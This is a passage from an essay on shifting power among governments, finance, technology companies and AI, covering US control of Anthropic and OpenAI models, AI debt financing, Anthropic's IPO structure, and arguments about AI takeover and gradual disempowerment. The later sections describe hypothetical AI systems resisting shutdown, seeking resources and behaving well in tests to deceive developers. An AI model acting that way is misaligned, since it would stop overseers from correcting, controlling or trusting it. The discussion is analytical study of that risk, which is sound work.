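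OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. As Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the White House asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was now deciding which organizations could use the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. If the report is right, officials were getting their way through requests, which leave much less of a public record than orders do.

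These measures also affected American allies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) reported in mid-June that the administration would refuse the other G7 countries access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Fable became available worldwide again on July 1, but Anthropic still had to negotiate with the government over foreign partners' access to Mythos. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it still had some access.

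Britain's institute is the best funded government body of its kind, but it had relied on companies to provide models voluntarily, and it lacked the American government's power over companies based in the United States. The claim that governments have the last word is therefore much stronger for the American government than for the British one. Most governments may not notice the difference between depending on an American company and depending on the American government until the two disagree.

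### Claude in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, suggests that a company can supply an army with AI without gaining power over the army, or even knowing what it does with the AI. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir that drew on Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools. Manson and Chang's *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* reports that the system helped to generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by April 6.

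On the first day, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that he did not know whether Claude had played a part, because "we don't have access". He said a human had made the final decision and that policy had to remain with military decision makers. The Pentagon had not claimed responsibility for the strike and was still investigating it in June. Nobody has shown that Claude contributed to the strike, but the government knew, or could find out, how it had used Claude, while Amodei had no way to find out.

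By then the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of limits that Amodei had set on military uses of Claude, but it kept using Claude in the war. This suggests that the Pentagon and Anthropic depended on each other, and that the Pentagon could not easily do without Claude even though it officially distrusted the company.

Musk had far more control over Starlink in Ukraine, because SpaceX ran the service itself and could decide where it worked. Bremmer (2025) recounts in *The Technopolar Paradox* that Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and that even the Pentagon could not persuade him. Musk later said that American sanctions had kept the service off there and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn it on. He never received such an order, so the episode shows that a company can refuse its government's request,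 but not whether it would disobey an order.

### Who captures whom

In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer describes a world with two poles, each with its own form of the fusion of company and state that worried him by 2025. In China, the state has total control over its technology companies and made this plain after 2020, when it turned on Jack Ma of Alibaba. In the United States, technology companies and their owners increasingly shape state policy. Bremmer expects most other advanced economies to follow the American model, while much of the global South may prefer the Chinese one.

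Bremmer attributes the American merger partly to a change in technology. Social networks could grow with little help from governments, but AI, space technology and quantum computing need public money or support, so entrepreneurs who once wanted to escape the state now have a reason to capture it. Bremmer calls Musk's role in the second Trump administration "a leveraged buyout" because Musk gained influence over the agencies that regulated his companies and his rivals' in return for his campaign money. He cites a Senate report that put Musk's financial gain at $2.37 billion. American companies also benefit abroad, because foreign governments hesitate to regulate them if Washington might retaliate.

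When Bremmer wrote, there was already evidence that technologists had not fully captured the government. He acknowledged that the administration's policies on trade, immigration and science funding often went against what they wanted, and that the alliance might not last. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. Within a week he was quarrelling with Trump in public, and Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that takes American astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Trump could end Musk's role in government, which suggests that much of Musk's authority depended on Trump, though the government also needed the spacecraft.

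In China, too, the state and technology companies depend on each other. The MIT professor Alex Pentland, commenting on Walt's article for Boston Global Forum, said that China "could not govern so completely" without its dominance in technology. The Chinese state can discipline any one company, but it needs capable companies. Jagannathan notes that the state did not let Alibaba wither after the crackdown.

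The order against Anthropic is only limited evidence that the technology industry had not captured the American state, because the industry is not a single actor. The order followed a warning from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power. Nothing suggests that Amazon wanted a shutdown, but officials used one of their strongest powers on the basis of what one company had told them about another's product. A government that relies on companies for its information can keep all its legal powers and still have little control over which problems it hears about.

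Bremmer's most lasting worry is that the government might come to depend on private technology firms to do the work of the tens of thousands of civil servants whom Musk's cost-cutting team removed. Although a president can dismiss an adviser in a day, an agency may need years to rebuild its expertise.

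## The case that finance still decides

The US government and Amazon both spend more than they take in, so both need lenders or investors. People who believe finance still holds the most power argue that because lenders and investors fund both sides in the contest between governments and technology companies, neither side can go against them for long.

Lenders have power because they can withhold money. Governments mostly repay old bonds by selling new ones, so they always need willing buyers. If investors doubt a government's plans, they offer less for its bonds, which makes new borrowing more expensive. Nobody has to organize this, or even want to change the government's policy, since each investor is only protecting their own money. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck argued in *Buying Time* (2014) that an indebted state therefore has two constituencies: the citizens who vote every few years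 and the creditors who judge it at every bond auction.

The threat can work without a crisis. A finance minister who expects investors to object may drop a plan before announcing it, much as a politician may drop a law that Amazon's customers would dislike.

### The British bond crisis of 2022

The threat became real in Britain after September 23, 2022, when the new government of Liz Truss announced a package of tax cuts. According to Convex's *2022 UK Mini-Budget & Gilt Crisis*, the cuts totaled £45 billion, were unfunded, and came without a forecast from the official budget watchdog. Investors sold British government bonds, or gilts. A bond's yield, the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, rises as the price falls. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8% before the announcement to 5.1% on September 28, according to IFR's *LDI selling forces BoE to intervene in Gilt market*.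 City AM's *Truss mini-budget sparked five worst days on UK debt market on record* (2022) quotes a deputy governor of the Bank of England as saying that inflation-linked 30-year gilts had just had their five largest daily moves since records began in 2000.

Some of the selling had little to do with anyone's opinion of the tax cuts. Many British pension funds used a strategy called liability-driven investment, in which a fund borrows to buy more gilts than it could otherwise afford. Suppose a fund holds £100 of gilts, half of them bought with borrowed money. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the gilts are worth £80 and the fund still owes £50, so its own stake shrinks from £50 to £30. To bring its debt back to half the value of its gilts, it has to sell £20 of gilts and repay that much of the loan. When many funds do this at once, prices fall again and the funds have to sell more.

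Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis* reports that these funds sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks, and three firms accounted for 70% of the sales. The figures come from Gabor Pinter's Bank of England study, *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (2023). Bank Underground's *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024) finds that the forced sales pushed gilt prices well below what they would otherwise have been.

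The Bank of England stopped the spiral on September 28 by promising to buy long-dated gilts, and the 30-year yield fell below 4% the same day. But *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes the purchases as temporary by design, and the Bank refused to extend them beyond October 14. Truss dismissed her finance minister that day. His successor cancelled almost all of the tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on October 20.

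The government clearly gave way, but who forced it to is less clear. Truss first retreated over the top rate of income tax, after a revolt in her own party and while the Bank was already supporting the market. The Bank, a public body, could have kept buying gilts with newly created money, though inflation was already around 10%. So investors could bring down the policy partly because the Bank would not protect it from them indefinitely.

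Even the United States, whose bonds investors worldwide treat as safe, sometimes gives way to bond investors. In April 2025, President Trump paused most of his new tariffs for 90 days after US government bond prices fell sharply, and said he had been watching the bond market.

### Who pays for AI

Lenders long had little power over the largest technology companies, which could pay for nearly everything out of their own earnings, but AI has changed this. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft spent $207 billion on AI-related investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and expected to spend close to $750 billion over the full year.

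Most of that money still comes from the companies' own businesses. In June, GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle at $775 billion. Bank of America expected it to take up about 90% of the cash that their operations brought in, compared with 65% in 2025. By the third quarter Google, Meta and Amazon were each spending more than they took in. Goldman Sachs estimated in November that the big cloud companies had issued $296 billion of debt in 2026, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. Compared with the June estimate of spending, that is:

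$296 billion ÷ $775 billion ≈ 38%

The figures suggest that the companies' own cash covers more than half of the spending on data centers and debt covers most of the rest. Debt may have paid for less than 38% of the data centers, because a company can also use borrowed money to repay old loans or pay dividends. The companies have also begun to seek money from shareholders. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta was considering raising $95 billion.

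Companies can also borrow without the debt appearing in their accounts. A separate company raises the money and builds a data center, and the technology company takes a minority stake and signs a long lease. Lenders finance the project because they trust the tenant. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026).

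The Federal Reserve examined such commitments by Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle in November 2026, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. The companies' leases, contracts and guarantees could exceed $3 trillion, while the Fed expected the debt on their books to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The two sums are not directly comparable, because many of the payments in the $3 trillion are not due for years and some of the guarantees may never cost anything.

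The lenders include bond funds, insurance companies and private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. The largest American banks also had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and related borrowers, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). Finance has therefore come to depend on AI too. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that borrowing for advanced computing made up nearly a third of the bonds sold by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% three years earlier. A fund that buys bonds from these companies would find it hard to avoid AI altogether.

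Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, suggests that credit may determine the pace of AI. Brill runs a large bond business at the investment firm Invesco, so he sees AI from the lender's side. But the price of credit still restrains the richest companies only mildly. Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026) reported in August that the big cloud companies' bonds due in 2035 yielded 5.7%, about one percentage point more than a year earlier. An extra percentage point on $296 billion of debt costs about $3 billion a year, which is small compared with $775 billion of spending.

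### The sell-off of fall 2026

Investors put pressure on these companies in the fall. On October 29, after quarterly results came out, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value. A week later the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4% in a day. By November 25, the cost of insuring against a default by Oracle or Alphabet had reached a record, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Investors were worried about debt, uncertain returns and government action, since the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could lead to stricter rules for data centers.

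TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that they would keep spending heavily on data centers. The Ritz Herald's *Amazon, Alphabet and Intel Drop as AI Spending Spooks Markets* (2026) adds that Amazon kept to its plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026. These statements came before the worst of the sell-off, but lenders kept financing AI afterwards. Goldman Sachs counted $67 billion of new AI-related bonds between October 29 and mid-November, and expected the big cloud companies to borrow $440 billion in 2027.

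Weaker companies had to change their plans. CoreWeave rents out AI chips and has relied heavily on risky, high-interest bonds. The yield on some of them rose to almost 18%, and its chief executive said the company would not borrow in that market at such rates. Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load* reports that CoreWeave turned to advance payments from customers and a $4 billion loan at 7% to 7.5%. SB Energy, a developer that wanted to build the world's largest data center project in Ohio, had already postponed its stock market listing because, as Farrell explains in *Wall Street skeptical of data centre boom amid AI investment concerns*, its bankers could not find enough buyers at the price they wanted.

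Some apparent victories for investors had other causes. The Australian data centre operator NextDC shelved all its new projects in October, but The Straits Times' *Australian AI data centre operator NextDC shares shed 44% on revenue delay* attributes the company's troubles to delayed electricity upgrades, which had met local opposition. NextDC's shares fell after the announcement.

Lenders had turned down individual projects before the sell-off. Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025) reports that Oracle's main financial backer refused to fund a $10 billion data center in Michigan because of Oracle's rising debt and AI spending. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans for another data center after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. But according to AWP's *Markt*, a Swiss market report, this gave Meta a chance to take the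 site, and Nvidia supported Meta's talks with the developer. Lenders seem to influence which company builds a data center more than whether it gets built. If so, tighter credit could leave control of AI with the few companies that least need to borrow.

### Investors without a vote

A company's founders can also take investors' money without giving them control. Anthropic set out an unusually thorough way of doing this in the filing it made public on October 26, 2026, before selling shares on the stock market. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes five classes of shares:

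| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly held company | A single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
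| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a narrow set of issues |

The trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors, and the founders' single share is enough to elect the rest. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how the share votes. The seven own about 10% of the company in roughly equal parts, so four people with less than 6% can outvote everyone else on most questions. Issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' vote.

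The founders lose this control if the number of them in their joint company stays below three for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that even then, shareholders could not replace the whole board at once, because directors would serve staggered three-year terms.

Anthropic warned in the filing that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. The offering still raised about $93.5 billion, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Falls Over 9% Day After Record IPO*, and seven technology companies put in another $26 billion. Those companies, including Google and Nvidia, which paid $10 billion each, received Class N shares that generally carry no vote, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion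 IPO* (2026).

Investors did influence the price of Anthropic's IPO. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq fell. The final price implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

The founders' votes protect them from dismissal but don't guarantee that investors will buy the next batch of shares. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay more than $70 billion for computing over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030. The nearly $120 billion from the two share sales covers about a quarter of the larger sum. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, and four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, not quite enough to pay the first year's computing bill.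 Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and if it keeps growing quickly, Anthropic may come to need investors less. Otherwise, it will have to raise more money on whatever terms it can get.

Some of those terms may come from lenders. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic would like to use debt in the future. Lenders can influence a company without holding voting shares, because a loan contract can limit what the company does with its money and let them claim its assets if it doesn't pay.

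### Have technology companies replaced banks?

Google and Nvidia are financing a company that buys computing power from Google and uses Nvidia's chips. The Federal Reserve has drawn attention to this kind of circular financing, in which suppliers invest in AI companies that then spend the money on the suppliers' products. To that extent, technology companies have taken on some of the work of investment banks. Facebook went much further when it tried to create a currency.

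In June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency it planned to launch with 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. A reserve of bank deposits and government debt in several currencies would back each coin. Facebook had more than two billion users, so Libra could have become a widely used form of money that no central bank issued. France's finance minister said he could not allow it in Europe, and the G7 countries insisted that no such currency should start until its issuers had dealt with the risks.

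In October 2019, two Democratic senators wrote to three of the project's partners, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe, warning that regulators would look closely at all their payment business if they took part. All three left within days. Facebook and its remaining partners scaled the plan back to coins tied to single currencies, renamed it Diem, and arranged for a small California bank, Silvergate, to issue a dollar version. Diem never launched, and in January 2022 it sold its assets to Silvergate. Diem's chief executive said talks with federal regulators had made it clear that the project could not go ahead.

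According to David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, it ended after the Federal Reserve told the participating banks that it could not forbid the launch but was not comfortable with it. Marcus had reason to blame politicians, but his account fits the way the project lost its earlier partners. The banks themselves did little to stop Libra. No legislature had to ban it, because governments could pressure the regulated companies it needed.

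Other technology companies have mostly relied on banks to offer financial services. Apple Pay passes along payments from cards that banks issue. Apple tried lending its own money to shoppers through Apple Pay Later, but closed the service in 2024, little more than a year after it started. Goldman Sachs issued Apple's credit card but wanted to give up the business, and Apple announced in January 2026 that JPMorgan Chase would take over. Technology companies have gone furthest in China, where Alipay and WeChat Pay dominate mobile payments. But China's central bank has required both services since 2019 to keep all customer balances with it, and regulators halted the stock market listing of Alipay's owner, Ant Group, in 2020.

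Stablecoins, the kind of money that Libra was meant to be, have grown without Facebook. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The value of all stablecoins passed $300 billion in 2025, less than 2% of the deposits in American banks. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, are specialist companies rather than technology giants. The GENIUS Act, an American law of July 2025, requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of coins and forbids them to pay interest. It also bars listed companies outside finance, such as Meta or Amazon, from issuing stablecoins unless three senior financial officials all agree.

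In the United States, only institutions with a bank charter or something close to it can take insured deposits. They also have privileged access to the Federal Reserve's emergency loans and to accounts there, which banks use to settle payments with one another. Banks' privileged access to central bank accounts is weakening. Britain has let some payment companies hold accounts at its central bank since 2018, and in October 2025 a Federal Reserve governor proposed a limited account for similar companies, without access to loans.

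Stablecoins still depend on banks and on the government's support for banks. In March 2023, the stablecoin issuer Circle had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. Circle's coin, which was supposed to be worth a dollar, fell below 90 cents over a weekend. It recovered only after the US government stepped in to protect the bank's depositors, as it had stepped in for larger banks in 2008.

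## The case that technology could take power from people

When power passes between governments, banks and technology companies, it stays with people, since people run all three. But the last step of the succession claim is that people as a whole could lose power to technology. In one version of the modern argument, AI systems seize power. In the other, people hand over one job after another until they have little influence left. Both build on an older worry that modern societies already depend on machines and organizations that nobody can control.

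### Machines and organizations that nobody steers

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) argued in *Autonomous Technology* that people often adjust their purposes to suit the large technical systems they have, although they usually think of technology as a tool chosen to serve a purpose. He called this reverse adaptation. One of his examples is the American college entrance exam. Computers scored the answers, so the exam was multiple choice and did not test writing. Teachers warned the testing organization that schools would then stop valuing writing, although nobody had decided that it mattered less.

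Winner saw the same pattern in how large organizations deal with the markets and governments that should direct them. A manufacturer can buy its suppliers to avoid bargaining with them, and can advertise to create demand for what its factories already make. Regulators often end up serving the industry they regulate. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, asteroid colonies and flights to Mars. Winner thought the real reason for all these proposals was to keep the organization from falling apart.

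In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, Winner wanted to ask "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" He compared the situation to a car in which someone is still at the wheel but has less control than drivers expect. He did not mean that machines have wills of their own. People rarely choose to be in this position. The Society Pages describes what Winner called technological drift, in which people gradually commit themselves to technical networks without realizing how hard it will be to leave.

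Critics of this way of thinking call it reification, which means treating something that people make and maintain as if it were an independent force. Aberystwyth University's page on technological determinism lists the idea of autonomous technology as one form of it. The NASA example partly supports the critics, because aerospace companies and the cities that relied on them had plain reasons to want more projects. In 1971, Congress stopped funding another of Winner's examples, a supersonic airliner, and NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. These two cases show that politicians can redirect large technical organizations, though it may be hard.

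In *The Handover*, the political scientist David Runciman (2023) argues that people started building powerful artificial agents, namely states and corporations, a few hundred years ago. A state or corporation can do far more than any individual and can last indefinitely. In 2015, for example, the British government finished repaying money it had borrowed to fight the First World War, long after everyone who had agreed to the loan was dead. If Runciman is right, people have already handed over power once, and have mostly become richer and safer as a result.

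Runciman expects the future to depend more on how states, corporations and AI interact than on how individuals get along with AI. According to TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series Hosts David Runciman* (2024), societies need to adapt their checks on governments and corporations for use on AI. A New Statesman reviewer (2023) found Runciman's detached tone closer to "political quietism" than to critical distance.

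Runciman himself describes states and corporations as "both like and unlike AIs", as quoted in the Kirkus review of *The Handover*. The most important difference is probably that states and corporations consist of people. Employees can resign or talk to journalists, and soldiers can refuse to fire, but an AI system has no staff who could do the same.

### How an AI takeover might happen

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives one of the clearest statements of the case that agents with no people in them might take over. He counts nations and corporations as human agents, because human abilities limit them and human values guide them.

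Suppose a company tells an AI agent to make as much profit as possible over the next ten years. The agent cannot finish the job if someone shuts it down in the second year, and it could do the job better with more money and compute. An agent that is good at planning may therefore favor plans that keep it running and gain it resources, even though nobody gave it those goals. This is what "power-seeking" means here, and it requires no ambition or hatred of people. Many long-term goals would have this effect, whereas an agent whose task ends in an hour has much less to gain from seeking power.

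The danger arises if the agent is misaligned, because people will then want to correct it and it will have a reason to stop them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup.

His argument is about AI systems that can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming that the ones before it were true:

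| Premise | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | AI progress might be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialized systems that don't plan might do most of the work |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training might remove the problem, or testing might expose it |
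| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents might prompt people to act first |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | People might contain them |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives his overall estimate:

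0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith did not put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The first two premises are much less open to dispute now than they were in 2021, since companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and compete to build better ones. Treating both as certain and leaving the other numbers alone gives:

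0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

This is only a rough update. Carlsmith estimated the probabilities of the other premises when he thought people might have decades to prepare, and faster progress could make those premises more likely too.

Most of the remaining dispute is about the third and fifth premises. The third depends on how well developers can tell what goals a system has. They train AI systems by rewarding the behavior they observe, and don't choose the goals directly. A misaligned system that understood this could behave well in tests so that its developers would release it, which would give it more influence. It would have to know when it was being tested, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which breaks Carlsmith's argument into separate claims, lists this kind of awareness as a precondition. Carlsmith was unsure how common such deception would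 be, because it requires a system that cares about what happens after its release and can fool developers who are watching for it.

People might also use a system they know they can't fully trust. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees who are brilliant scientists but would seize power given the chance. In a pandemic, a government would be tempted to let them design a vaccine, and a company that refused their help would lose to one that accepted it.

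The fifth premise is doubtful because an AI system could seek power and fail to get it. Damage of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion by one estimate, and people remained in control. A power-seeking AI system would need to hide its actions and break into well-defended computers. It might also need more chips, which come from factories that cost billions of dollars. Its opponents would have their own AI systems. Carlsmith thinks that early failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power.

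But Carlsmith does not think people can count on such warnings. A developer who penalizes a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that the developer would detect. A more capable system would also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, and would not make them. Incidents could then become rarer even as the danger grew. Even if everyone understood the problem, careful companies might still lose business to careless ones. He compares this to climate change, which governments have still not stopped, though scientists first calculated the effect in 1896.

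AI systems could take over without any one of them ruling the world. Similarly, chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them, even though no single human rules the world.

### How people could lose power gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. The first of their six claims is that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.

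The second claim explains why they do. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because the systems can't work without people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labor, and about 70% is consumer spending. The figures overlap because the first counts output as income and the second counts it as spending. In this economy, people mostly make things for other people. Wages give workers money to spend, and their spending influences what companies produce.

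The third claim is that people will lose both kinds of influence if these systems come to rely on them less. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to decide what to calculate. AI may be able to do both. A company that keeps people involved in every decision could then be slower and more expensive than its competitors, so even a reluctant manager would have a reason to hand decisions over to AI. Workers who lost their wages would also lose their influence as customers.

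People could start to lose power before AI agents work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. The assistants might make these teams' work reflect different values from work done without AI. If the teams were also more efficient, their work could become the norm in much of the economy and culture.

The fourth claim is that AI will be better at following incentives that are already bad for people. Media companies already test what keeps people watching, and AI could find and exploit psychological weaknesses much faster than they do. Beliefs that ruined the communities that held them have also tended to disappear with those communities, which limited the harm. If AI systems could spread such beliefs themselves, the beliefs could survive without human believers.

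The fifth claim is that problems in one system make the others worse. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. Even a sensible remedy can have this effect. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend less on employers but more on the government, which would no longer depend on them for taxes.

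The sixth claim is that people would eventually be unable to command resources or influence what happens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich but have less and less say in how the economy and the state work. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI operations outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could be hard to notice, since the economy would be growing and most people might be better off.

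People can rely on AI without losing power, just as they depend on the electricity grid but can still replace those who run it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of getting their influence back. Officials could lose power and still keep their titles, as the House of Lords kept its chamber after losing most of its power.

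Unlike a takeover, gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so aligning AI systems with their users would not be enough to prevent it. Gradual disempowerment could also make a takeover easier because, as Carlsmith notes, an AI system could more easily take control of factories and weapons that don't need human workers.

### Rulers who no longer need people

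The gradual argument gives a reason why the last step in the succession claim would differ from the earlier ones, in which no holder of power could ignore people completely. A chief needed warriors, a king needed soldiers and taxpayers, and a bank needs borrowers who earn enough to repay it. Technology companies need engineers and customers, and their platform power depends on their users' loyalty. In Susan Strange's terms, people have always had some structural power over their rulers, because they control the work and obedience that rulers need.

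Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people partly because they needed taxes and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and they may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their neighbors. If AI systems could do the work, generate the tax revenue, watch the population and operate the weapons, rulers would no longer need people's support.

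The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Its government has less reason to consult them and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, expect governments that rely on taxes from AI to behave similarly. They propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to set charges for their models, and want governments to pass this tax while they still have a reason to care about their citizens.

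Irwin and colleagues also say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The Gulf monarchies have often given their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, which looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil in 1969, and it still is one. This suggests institutions can survive such a change if they are strong beforehand, which supports the case for acting early.

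No oil state fully tests the argument, because they all still need people, though not always their own citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work.

History also suggests that being needed is not enough to give people power. Slaveholders depended on enslaved people's labor but used violence to stop them from withholding it, so enslaved people had very little power. People do not always lose their rights when they stop working, either. Retired people in democracies keep their pensions, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to retire. It is less clear that such rights would last if almost nobody worked.

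Even if rulers stopped needing most people, power might only pass to the few who controlled the AI systems. For technology to take power from everyone, those few would have to lose control as well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push decision-makers at every level to delegate more to AI, because those who refused would lose to those who delegated. That is plausible while many companies and governments are competing, but a company or government that used AI to get far ahead of its rivals would face much less pressure to delegate.

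If competition did push everyone to delegate, power might not pass to any new holder. Companies and governments could keep responding to one another's moves, with no person or AI system in charge of the result. Winner's question, "What governs?", would then be a better question than "Who governs?"

### Would people resist?

People who were losing their jobs and influence might fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation, but leave out feedback that would slow it down. They also treat the public as onlookers. He considers a smooth slide into disempowerment unlikely because disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organized resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and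 farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

Jedlička expects AI to divide society. People whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while those who have lost work or autonomy might organize against them. Many who lose their jobs will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. The mere expectation of very advanced AI could change politics enough to redirect or stop its development, which he calls a "social singularity". In that case, predictions of disempowerment could help prevent it.

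The best reply is that resistance has depended on human participation, which AI could replace. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it became a threat, without relying on soldiers who might change sides. They discuss taxes on AI and laws that require human oversight, but expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because companies would try to get around them and countries that imposed them could fall behind those that did not.

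The historical examples give both sides some support. The Luddites lost, and real wages in Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 even though output per worker rose. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, but the strike worked because the studios still needed writers.

Jedlička concedes that a gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power. His objection is therefore a convincing argument against a smooth and inevitable decline, but it doesn't show that people would win. They would probably have the best chance early on, while employers and governments still needed them, but their loss of influence would also be hardest to see then.

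### Could people keep power by owning the machines?

People might not need wages to keep their influence if they owned the companies that replaced them. Shareholders could live on dividends, spend the money as they liked and vote on how the companies behaved. If AI made the economy grow quickly, even a modest investment could support a family.

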